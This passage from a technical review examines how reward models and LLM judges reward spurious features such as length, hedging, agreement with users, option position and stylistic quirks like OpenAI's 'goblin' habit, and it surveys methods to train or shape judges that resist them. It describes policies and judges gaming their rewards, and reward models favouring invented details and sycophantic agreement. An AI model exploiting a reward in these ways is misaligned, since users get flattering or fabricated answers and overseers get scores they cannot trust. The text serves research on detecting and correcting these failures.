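Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. A language model wrote a wrong solution and a correct one to each problem, averaging 184 and 171 words, and then expanded the correct one to an average of 477 words. An unbiased judge should prefer the correct solution equally often at either length, even if a reader might find 477 words too many for a grade-school problem. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise but picked it 84% of the time when it was verbose, so its apparent skill came from the solution's length. All four newer models did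 worse when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the older preference for length.

The pooled correlations on RewardBench 2 are positive for all five models, between 0.27 and 0.61, so they do not show this reversal. A developer who relied on them would conclude that the newer models still favor long answers.

Fein and colleagues tested hedging on four sets of questions. Hedging the correct answer lowered its win rate against a direct wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. With Skywork-Llama-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, as the judge, the drop was 27 points. The penalty often had little to do with whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one 99.7%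 of the time when it could pick out that answer and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. On one set of trivia questions, the AllenAI model came closer to the ideal of preferring the direct version only when it could pick out the correct answer, with figures of 85% and 24%.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can affect these models' scores, although the order of two responses can't, because each model scores one response at a time. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and report deviations in accuracy of 2 to 28%, although the leading Skywork model's accuracy varied by less than 1 point on MMLU. The DeBERTa model favored the last option, while the newer models tended to favor the first option over the last. The effect also appeared when the question listed its options in an ordinary sentence.

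To test for agreement with users, the researchers added "I think the answer is" and a suggested answer to each question. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion, since deferring to the user can be sensible when a model can't answer correctly on its own. An ideal model would never agree with a wrong suggestion on these questions, but the five models did so 24% to 63% of the time. The DeBERTa model agreed with 63% of wrong suggestions and 60% of correct ones, so whether the user was right made almost no difference. The AllenAI model agreed with nearly every correct suggestion but also with 58% of the wrong ones.

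Fein and colleagues last tested whether reward models favor the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they computed how probable a response was under that model, compared with the median of the other nine, and correlated the result with the reward over 4,800 responses. The correlations had an average size of about 0.1, which corresponds to 1% of the variation in reward ranks. The largest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and the language model Qwen2.5-7B, and all five reward models gave higher scores to text in Qwen2.5-7B's style. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the test pools all prompts and does not hold quality constant, so responses in that style may simply have been better.

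Fein and colleagues also used their pairs to correct the reward models by changing their internals. This worked better for length, hedging and position than for agreement with users.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a spurious reward that affected several generations of the company's models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check those words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming, but use of the words rose much further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

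ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as those in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality called for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

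The audit compared outputs for the same task, so differences between tasks can't explain the result. But an output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. To separate the effect of the word from the effect of the style, OpenAI would have had to score the same outputs with the creatures edited out.

OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins and gremlins rose there during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. Such a habit can spread further when some of the model's outputs from reinforcement learning are reused in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. The model then shows the habit more readily. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins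 and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI resorted to an instruction in Codex that told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's request clearly called for it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces the instruction.

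### Where the correlations come from

A creature metaphor is a fair sign of a playful style, so a judge of playfulness has some reason to reward it. Many spurious features, such as length, are likewise partial signs of quality at first, which the judge then comes to reward everywhere.

Some of these correlations come from labelers' habits. Movva, Milli and colleagues searched seven preference datasets for features that predict which response labelers chose, adjusting for length (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, 2025). On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of being chosen by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, an uncertain or evasive answer lowered it by 14 points, which could teach a judge the kind of penalty on hedging that Fein and colleagues measured. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit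 and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes these datasets trains the judge on conflicting preferences.

Even sensible choices by labelers can produce a misleading correlation. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the labelers described themselves as politically center or left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was off-topic for those prompts. A judge trained on this data could learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment.

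Movva and colleagues also trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena data. It scored only 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons with the strongest preference against refusals and retrained the model. It scored 46.2% on safety and did about as well as before on everything else.

Synthetic data adds its own correlations because language models write many of the responses in preference datasets, and a judge can learn to recognize which model wrote a response. A judge that misses weaker models' errors can learn to reward phrases that a stronger model uses often, much as it learns to reward length. Any policy can then score higher by using those phrases. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that reward models trained on two sets of human preferences memorized which model had written a response,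 and that they relied too much on simple features, such as length and compliance with the request, when judging unfamiliar pairs.

Some biases exist before a reward model is trained on preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and found that the values the models favored differed depending on the language model each started from. Relabeling comparisons may not remove this kind of bias.

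### Features nobody thought to test

A matched-pair test can only check a feature that someone has named, so it misses features nobody would think to test, such as goblins. Wang and colleagues automated the search for features to test. A language model reads several responses to a prompt together with their scores and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share. Other models build matched pairs for each proposal, and the program keeps the features that the reward model favors most and Claude favors least. A language model then writes variations on these features, and the cycle repeats.

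The search, run on Skywork-V2-8B with prompts on 20 topics, produced 17 candidates in 7 of the topics, and 10 passed a final test on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers to political questions. The search found it by luck. One sampled response contained a typo, so the language model proposed typos, which the reward model penalized, then repeated words, which it penalized more, and then extra spacing, which it rewarded.

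More worryingly, the search found that the reward model favored answers with an unsourced quotation from an official when the question was about an event that never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature of their own, specific invented details about the event. Such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but Claude preferred the answers that contained them only 16% of the time.

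However, people can disagree about the ranking that defines a bias. One of the 10 confirmed biases is a preference for telling people who want their conspiracy theory affirmed to see a mental health professional if the subject distresses them, and many people would consider that good advice.

Language models are better at proposing plausible explanations than correct ones. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models why a reward model had scored one response above another, then tested each explanation in two ways. Adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. Only 35 to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model. The researchers then trained smaller models to prefer explanations that pass, which raised the share to between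 38% and 48%.

Other methods extract features from a model's internal numbers. Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a long list of numbers as a few active features. They gave it the difference between the numerical representations of two responses, and a language model then named each feature based on examples. The 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active for any pair of responses, recovered 67% of a full reward model's advantage over guessing. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies the technique inside a reward model, where one feature responds to calculation and programming and another to ethical matters such as privacy.

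These searches work only if the feature occurs in the responses they examine. Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases in a reward model and found that their search was most likely to propose the right feature when some of the sampled responses had it and others lacked it. Movva and colleagues point out a similar limit in preference data. If the two responses in every pair express equally secular values, we can't tell from the labels whether people prefer secular or traditional ones. A policy in training also writes responses unlike any in a fixed audit set, and some may contain a rewarded feature that the audit never covered. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) instead uses the reward model to guide a search for cases that it misjudges, without a preset list of features.

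## Training reward models to ignore irrelevant features

A developer who finds that a reward model favors long answers can correct its scores or train a new model that doesn't learn the preference. Retraining has to counteract the ordinary loss, which rewards the use of any feature that helps predict labelers' choices. Researchers have tried to keep models from learning irrelevant features by changing the training data, the model's architecture or the loss.

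### Changing the data

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note that length and bold type depend only on the response, while quality also depends on the prompt. They take a prompt with its winning and losing responses and add four responses from two other prompts, which gives 14 new comparisons. In eight of them, one of the prompt's own responses is labeled the winner over a borrowed one. In the other six, two borrowed responses are labeled a tie. Long responses borrowed from other prompts therefore lose or tie, so length predicts the label less well. The developer doesn't have to specify which features the reward model should ignore.

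In the invented length data, the longer answer won 45 of the 75 pairs without a detectable error, which gives a length bonus of 0.41. Adding 75 ties, each counted as half a win for the longer answer, changes the best fit to σ(b) = (45 + 37.5)/150 = 0.55 and cuts the bonus to about 0.20. This assumes that the judge gives the same bonus whatever the prompt. A more flexible judge could learn to reward length only in answers that address the prompt, and the ties would then leave the bonus at 0.41.

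Liu and colleagues trained a reward model starting from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. They began with 700,000 comparisons and added only new ones that an ordinary reward model predicted poorly, which brought the total to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on its reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

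They also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses and to label data for direct preference optimization (DPO). The win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, statistically adjusted for response length, rose from 40.5% to 62.8% for best-of-64 and from 33.5% to 52.5% for DPO. The unadjusted win rate for DPO rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, so most of DPO's adjusted gain came from winning about as often with much shorter responses. Leaving out the ties lowered the adjusted DPO figure by less than a point.

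Training a reward model on responses paired with the wrong prompts can't remove every bias. A response that flatters a user's opinion no longer agrees with the user when it is paired with another prompt, so these pairs don't teach the model to ignore agreement.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that trains reward models on edited answers. A language model first lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The better of the two versions becomes the preferred answer in a new training pair.

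An edit can have side effects, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore places the same two versions under an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when Δ = 0. The developer needs a list of what makes answers good, but no list of spurious features.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on reWordBench, which rewords responses or adds irrelevant text without changing their meaning. Crome did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. They also used Crome and RRM separately to pick the best of 32 responses to each RewardBench prompt. GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better for 45% of the prompts, RRM's better for 22%, and the rest as ties.

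Some of Crome's advantage may come from the model that writes the edits, because the edits bring what that model has learned about accurate and safe answers into the training data. Crome led RRM on RewardBench by 5.3 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the edits, and by 2.6 points when the open model Gemma-3-27B did.

### Changing the architecture

*ODIN* (2024) introduced a reward model with two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. Training fits the sum of the two to labelers' choices and adds the loss

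|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length).

This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with length. Another term keeps the weights behind the two scores orthogonal. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score, r_Q, alone. The method works only for a feature that the developer has identified and can measure.

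In the original experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned from 22,065 human comparisons. The rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the training loss computes its correlations over batches that mix many prompts, and much of the preference for length remained within pairs of responses. The new model agreed with labelers 82% of the time when they chose the longer response and 45% of the time when they chose the shorter one. Since labelers chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, the model must have picked it in about 73% of them, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model.

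Zero correlation is also the wrong target if longer answers are better on average. In the invented data, the longer answer was the only correct one in 40 pairs and the shorter one in 10. A judge that detected every error would therefore tend to score longer answers higher, and ODIN's loss would penalize it for that.

ODIN nevertheless improved policies in full reinforcement learning, both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that needs no critic. At equal lengths above 210 tokens, GPT-4 rated these policies higher than those trained on an ordinary reward model. Eight college students also preferred their responses when comparing outputs for 60 prompts per group.

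Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate quality from everything else without naming a feature. A reward model first turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h. Their method, CausalRM, maps h to two shorter lists, a "causal" part z_c with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part z_n with 512. Only z_c feeds into the score. The training loss is

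L_pref + λ₁KL_c + λ₂KL_n + λ₃L_rec − λ₄L_adv.

L_pref is the usual preference loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can carry, and L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from both parts. L_adv is the loss of an adversary, a small predictor trained to guess the labelers' choice from z_n. The rest of the model is trained to raise L_adv, which removes information about the choice from z_n.

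Because length helps predict labelers' choices, the model can in principle defeat the adversary by moving length out of z_n and into z_c, where it can influence the score.

CausalRM did better in tests than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected responses. Compared with training on clean data, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy, while CausalRM lost 1.7. Removing the adversary made CausalRM 3.3 points less accurate on this test, so the adversary helped even though the planted phrase predicted the training labels.

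The researchers also changed the final answer in correct math solutions to a wrong one and left the rest alone. CausalRM scored the altered solution lower than the original in 86% of cases, and the ordinary reward model did so in 65%. The policy's accuracy on two math benchmarks was 66.9% before reinforcement learning. After full training with PPO, it was 74.0% with CausalRM and 67.8% with the ordinary reward model.

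### Adding a penalty

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) penalizes a reward model when its scores depend on a specified feature. For length, the method sorts responses into bins by length and uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure the distance between the score distributions of every pair of bins. It adds the sum of these distances to the preference loss. Unlike linear correlation, MMD can detect nonlinear dependence. But the penalty has the same flaw as ODIN's loss, because it also applies when longer answers deserve their higher scores.

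An information bottleneck needs no named feature. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend InfoRM, a method from 2024 that forces the reward model to compress each response into a short code z before scoring it. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(r_w − r_l) + β(KL_w + KL_l),

where w and l stand for the winner and loser, and each KL term measures how much information the code carries about its response. A larger β makes the model discard more. The hope is that it will discard whatever doesn't help predict preferences. Length does help, though, and takes very little information to encode, so a bottleneck has no particular reason to remove it.

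The code can also help detect when the policy is exploiting the reward. Miao and colleagues found that responses that did this had codes far from those of responses the model gave before reinforcement learning. They therefore track the share of these outliers during training and can stop when it rises. They also penalize this distance in the policy's reward.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reward responses for reflecting the prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the features of a response. It learns from four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, so that differences in style between the four tend to average out. The reconstruction error s is low when a response stays close to the prompt. The researchers then freeze the decoder and train the reward model with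 the loss

−log σ[(r_w − r_l) + k(s_w − s_l)].

If the winner has the lower error, the added term increases the loss, and the reward model has to raise the winner's score further to compensate.

The decoder scored the original answer as closer to the prompt than a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It did no better than chance at telling preferred from rejected responses, so its signal adds information missing from the labels. With this term in the loss, a 9B model's RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. When the model chose the best of eight responses, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the unadjusted rate stayed at 41.0%. Lu and colleagues did not train a policy on the new reward.

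Lu and colleagues' method, CARP, has a weakness on safety questions, where the best response may be a refusal that looks off-topic. They switch the term off for the 7% of training pairs where the conflict is greatest, but the 9B model's accuracy on safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. CARP can also favor an answer that is on topic but wrong.

### How the methods compare

Two of the newer studies retrained RRM as a baseline. The table shows the average accuracy over RewardBench's four categories for models with 9 billion parameters. A pairwise model takes both responses as input and picks one, while a scalar model scores each separately.

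| Experiment | Ordinary training | RRM | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM's original test, pairwise | 80.6% | 84.2% | – |
| Crome's test, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Crome's test, scalar | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| CARP's test, scalar | 83.1% | 84.4% | 85.4% |

RRM improved on ordinary training in every comparison, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. CARP's lead over RRM is only 1 point here, and with a 2B model RRM did slightly better than CARP when every pair had equal weight. Crome's advantage over RRM comes mostly from safety questions. In the scalar test, Crome scored 84% on safety and RRM scored 73%, but on the hardest chat questions Crome scored 66% and RRM scored 69%.

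Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with InfoRM and with the two methods that need a named feature. The table shows accuracy on five math benchmarks outside the training data and on two sets of dialogue comparisons with the planted phrase.

| Reward model | Feature named beforehand | Math | Dialogue with planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | no | 83.0% | 59.2% |
| InfoRM | no | 82.5% | 66.8% |
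| ODIN | yes | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| MMD penalty | yes | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| CausalRM | no | 85.6% | 70.6% |

The older methods all helped against the planted phrase but made little difference in mathematics. InfoRM did much worse in full training, where a policy trained on its scores reached only 48.0% on the two math benchmarks, down from 66.9% before training, because it often left out the final answer in the required format. Yang and colleagues used InfoRM's recommended settings, but they were testing a rival method, and more tuning might have prevented this failure.

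ODIN performed better in Liu and colleagues' comparison. After DPO, its length-adjusted win rate was 48.3%, close to RRM's 52.5%. It also scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. But its unadjusted win rate was 37.1%, below the ordinary reward model's 41.1%.

### Updating the judge during training

A reward model that ignores irrelevant features at first can still misjudge the unfamiliar responses that a policy writes later in training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes a response. After each policy update, R2M trains a small part of the reward model on two responses from a group, treating the highest-scoring one as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as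 the loser. A second loss term widens the gaps between scores. The method needs no new human labels, and no one has to specify which features to ignore.

Huang and colleagues tested R2M in full reinforcement learning. They trained an 8B Llama model with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%, and its responses became shorter. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

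These results don't show that R2M removes spurious preferences. Its labels come from the reward model's own scores, so if the model favors long answers, the "winner" will tend to be long and the update can strengthen the bias. Huang and colleagues argue that the gap-widening term is harmless because random errors cancel out on average. But a bias towards length wouldn't cancel, because it pushes scores in the same direction every time.

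### Whether these methods find causes

Many of these papers describe their methods as causal, but preference labels alone aren't always enough to identify which features cause a preference. Liu and colleagues prove this for the case where a spurious feature and quality are perfectly correlated.

Theorems guaranteeing that a model can recover the causes assume more varied data. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that a model can isolate the n hidden factors shared by several reward tasks if the tasks include n linearly independent sets of weights on those factors. The theorem behind CausalRM assumes several environments in which spurious features behave differently while the link between quality and reward stays the same. But CausalRM trains on a single preference dataset and uses no information about environments, so the theorem doesn't explain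 its results.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that Crome can recover the true reward with an error that grows only slowly with the number of spurious features. Their proof assumes that edits are ideal and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The second assumption fails whenever making an answer clearer also makes it longer, and they designed Crome's ties partly to deal with this problem.

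Preference labels alone can't show which features are irrelevant, so each method relies on an assumption about them. RRM assumes that features independent of the prompt don't matter, ODIN's designer specifies length as irrelevant, and Crome relies on a language model's list of the attributes that make an answer good. When every labeled comparison pairs a long correct answer with a short wrong one, Crome can add a pair in which the same answer appears with and without an error, at nearly the same length, so the reward model can learn the value of correctness apart from length. If the language model misses errors or misjudges what people value, the reward model learns those mistakes.

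### Retraining or correcting afterwards

The extra work of retraining varies widely. Training CausalRM took 6.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 6.2 for an ordinary reward model of the same size. RRM requires training an ordinary model first and then a second one on more than three times as much data, and Crome requires a language model to write and check the edits. With ODIN or the MMD penalty, the developer must also retrain whenever a new bias turns up.

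In return, the developer doesn't have to tune a correction for each policy. *ODIN* compared its method with subtracting a fixed number of points per token from an ordinary reward model's score during reinforcement learning. The subtraction improved the trade-off between quality and length less than ODIN did, although it was tested in fewer runs. A fixed penalty removes only a straight-line relationship with length, and the right penalty can change as the policy's responses change.

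For CARP, retraining a reward model may give nearly the same result as correcting an existing model's scores. Lu and colleagues show that, in theory, their loss produces the ordinary reward minus k times the reconstruction error. A developer could subtract that amount from an existing model's scores and choose k without retraining, but would then have to run the decoder on every response.

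## Shaping the reward that trains a reasoning judge

Developers often train reasoning judges with reinforcement learning. The judge is then a policy with its own reward, and it can exploit that reward just as a language model can exploit a judge.

### One point for the right verdict

Usually the judge reads a prompt and two responses, writes its assessment and names the better response. Its reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Some judges score one response at a time. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, rewards a judge by comparing its 0-to-9 score with a "gold-standard" judge's score. In either case, a GRPO group consists of several assessments of the same input.

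A judge that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time, whereas a faulty derivation rarely produces the right answer to a math problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' assessments with critiques that people had written of the same responses. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 26% came with a flawed critique, compared with 44% for the 7B judge RM-R1. In one example, a judge correctly prefers one of two answers about the French Revolution, but only because it lists more factors. The judge calls both answers factually correct, missing historical errors that a person found in the rejected answer. Because the verdict is correct, the assessment still earns the full reward, so training makes the judge more likely to favor answers that list more factors.

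An outcome reward can strengthen a bias in the labels. In the invented length data, the judge could detect no difference in correctness in 75 pairs, and the longer answer won 60% of them. This gave a Bradley–Terry reward model a modest length bonus. On these pairs, a reasoning judge that picks the longer answer with probability q receives an average reward of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. Training therefore pushes the judge to always choose the longer answer in such pairs.

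The outcome reward also gives no gradient when all the verdicts in a group agree. Every assessment then earns the group's average, so every advantage is zero, even if some assessments are much better reasoned. If each of G samples independently picks a given side with probability p, they all agree with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For eight samples this is 43% at p = 0.9 and 85% at p = 0.98, so the problem grows as the judge's verdicts become more consistent.

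### Rewards for format and tool use

A program has to extract the verdict from the judge's text, so developers commonly reward the judge for following a set format. If they simply add format points to the total, the judge can collect them with a wrong verdict. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, multiply instead. Their judge can write and run Python code, and it earns

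R = C × (0.1 + 0.9T),

where C is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. T is 1 if the output follows the format and the code runs without errors in at most three calls, and 0 otherwise. A right verdict with a formatting fault earns 0.1, while a wrong verdict earns nothing however neat it is.

In one test, the judge had to choose between two responses to a request for a letter written entirely in capitals and containing at least 40 Os. An untrained 8B model tried to count the Os by reading, got 23 and 20, and chose the second response. The trained judge's program counted 58 and 60 and found lowercase letters in the second response, so the judge chose the first. When Xu and colleagues repeated the training without code execution, accuracy fell on reasoning and instruction following but rose slightly on chat and safety.

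The tool reward checks only that the code runs, so a judge could satisfy it with a program that tests nothing relevant, or run code where none is needed. To discourage needless calls, Xu and colleagues give full credit on safety and general helpfulness prompts only if the judge uses no tools. Syntax errors fell from 5.0% before training to 1.2% after, and the better accuracy on reasoning suggests that much of the code was useful.

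### Rewards for consistency

A judge that compares two responses may favor whichever comes first. One remedy is to show it each pair in both orders and reward it for choosing the same response both times. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge called J1 is trained this way. But a judge that always picks the longer response also makes the same choice in both orders, so it earns this reward even when its verdicts are wrong.

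The judge that Qian and colleagues trained was much more consistent than accurate. On PPE, a set of multilingual preference pairs, it chose the same response in both orders for 75% of pairs, but this choice matched the label for only 35% of all pairs and contradicted it for 40%. A developer could reward only verdicts that are correct in both orders, but a judge that relies on length would still earn this reward whenever labelers chose the longer response.

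### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A judge is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are right. To encourage this, a developer can have the judge state its confidence p in the verdict and give it a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
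| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

Reporting 0.9 confidence instead of 0.6 raises the reward by 0.15 when the verdict is right and lowers it by 0.45 when the verdict is wrong, so it raises the average reward only if the judge is right more than 75% of the time. In general, a judge that reports confidence p and is right with probability q receives an average reward of 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p². The slope of this expression in p is 2(q − p), so the average is highest at p = q, when the judge reports its true chance of being right. Assessments with the same verdict but different confidence also receive different rewards, which restores a gradient in groups where the verdicts are unanimous.

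On its own, this reward lets a judge earn a perfect 1 by choosing the worse response and stating a confidence of 0. Adding a point for a right verdict closes this loophole, because a calibrated judge's average total becomes 1 + q², which rises with accuracy.

Calibration does not remove a bias in the labels. On the 75 invented pairs, the reward is highest when the judge's confidence in the longer answer is 0.6. The judge therefore no longer gains by being certain, but it keeps the length preference that a Bradley–Terry model would learn.

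The formula is a form of the Brier score, one of several "proper" scoring rules, under which a model scores best on average by reporting its true confidence. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five such rules to train models to forecast real events. The resulting models differed in calibration, and the one trained on a logarithmic rule had the lowest calibration error. A judge's calibrated probability can also serve directly as the policy's reward, as in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026).

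### A composite reward in practice

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, combined several of these terms to train a judge for English and Indian languages at the company Gnani.AI. Starting from a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, the judge gives each response a helpfulness score and then ranks the pair. GRPO trains it on these terms:

| Term | Reward |
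|---|---|
| Ranking favors the correct response | +4 |
| Calibration | −1.2 H₁.₅(ranking error) − 0.6 [H₁(first score's error) + H₁(second score's error)] |
| Ranking contradicts the helpfulness scores | −0.5 |
| Program can't extract a verdict | −8 |

H is the Huber loss, which equals half the squared error up to the threshold in its subscript and grows linearly beyond it. This calibration term compares the judge's scores and ranking with those in the labels, which the confidence formula above does not do. Raj and colleagues clip the total reward for a readable verdict to between −6 and 4, so even the worst readable verdict gets a higher reward than an unreadable one.

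Suppose two assessments favor the correct response and give exact helpfulness scores, but one misses the labeled ranking by one step and the other by two. They earn 4 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 3.4 and 4 − 1.2 × 1.875 = 1.75. An outcome reward would give both the same score. In 78% of groups, all samples chose the same side, so the calibration term provided a gradient where a reward based on the verdict alone would have provided none.

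Standard GRPO would exaggerate small differences in these groups. If half the assessments get a reward of 3.4 and half get 3.3, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half had been right and half wrong. Raj and colleagues subtract the group's average but skip the division, which leaves advantages of +0.05 and −0.05.

The calibration term pushes an unsure judge toward middling rankings, since these limit the largest possible error. Raj and colleagues also adjust the reward to bring the mix of rankings in each batch closer to the mix in the labels. At the start of training, a third of the judge's rankings would have had to change for the two mixes to match. By the end, only 8% would have had to change, and accuracy had not fallen. The judge can avoid the −0.5 penalty by choosing a ranking first and then making up scores to fit it, and Raj and colleagues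 report no separate result for this penalty. They don't reward the judge for being consistent when the two responses are swapped, but they show every pair in both orders, so the judge gains nothing by always favoring the first response.

The finished judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies both the style and the substance of responses, while a judge with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3%. The gap was widest on hard pairs, where style and substance favor different responses (86.4% to 77.4%). This suggests that the finished judge relies less on style than the larger model does, but the two differ in too many ways to attribute the result to the reward. A language model labeled the Indian-language pairs, and no one has checked the judge against people's preferences in those languages.

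Even with a penalty of −8, some assessments ended before the verdict when Raj and colleagues limited them to 4,096 tokens, which lowered accuracy on another benchmark from 88.3% to 83.7%. A policy trained using the judge gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark but lost 24 to 38 points on tasks that call for a short answer copied from a text, because it had learned to put the answer in a sentence.

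### Weights that change during training

When a reward has several terms, the judge learns some of them much faster than others. Qian and colleagues train a 14B judge to write out a panel discussion in which three imagined speakers each give a verdict, argue if they disagree, and leave the decision to a final judge. Separate rewards cover the outcome, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and the format. The judge learned the format after about 50 steps, while its scores on the other terms kept improving.

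Their method, AdaReward, sets a target for the average of each reward and raises the weight w of any term that falls short. If δ is the target minus the current average, the method computes

w̃ = w(1 + αδ) and then w_new = βw + (1 − β)w̃,

with a larger α for terms below target than for terms above it. Take a weight of 1, α = 2 and β = 0.9. A reward that averages 0.6 against a target of 0.9 has δ = 0.3, so w̃ is 1.6 and the new weight is 1.06. Limits on w̃ keep any term from taking over or vanishing. Compared with fixed weights, adaptive ones raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 85.0% to 87.5% on RM-Bench. The rule can't tell why a term falls short, though. If labelers chose at random in many pairs, the outcome reward may never reach its target, and AdaReward will keep increasing the weight on noisy labels.

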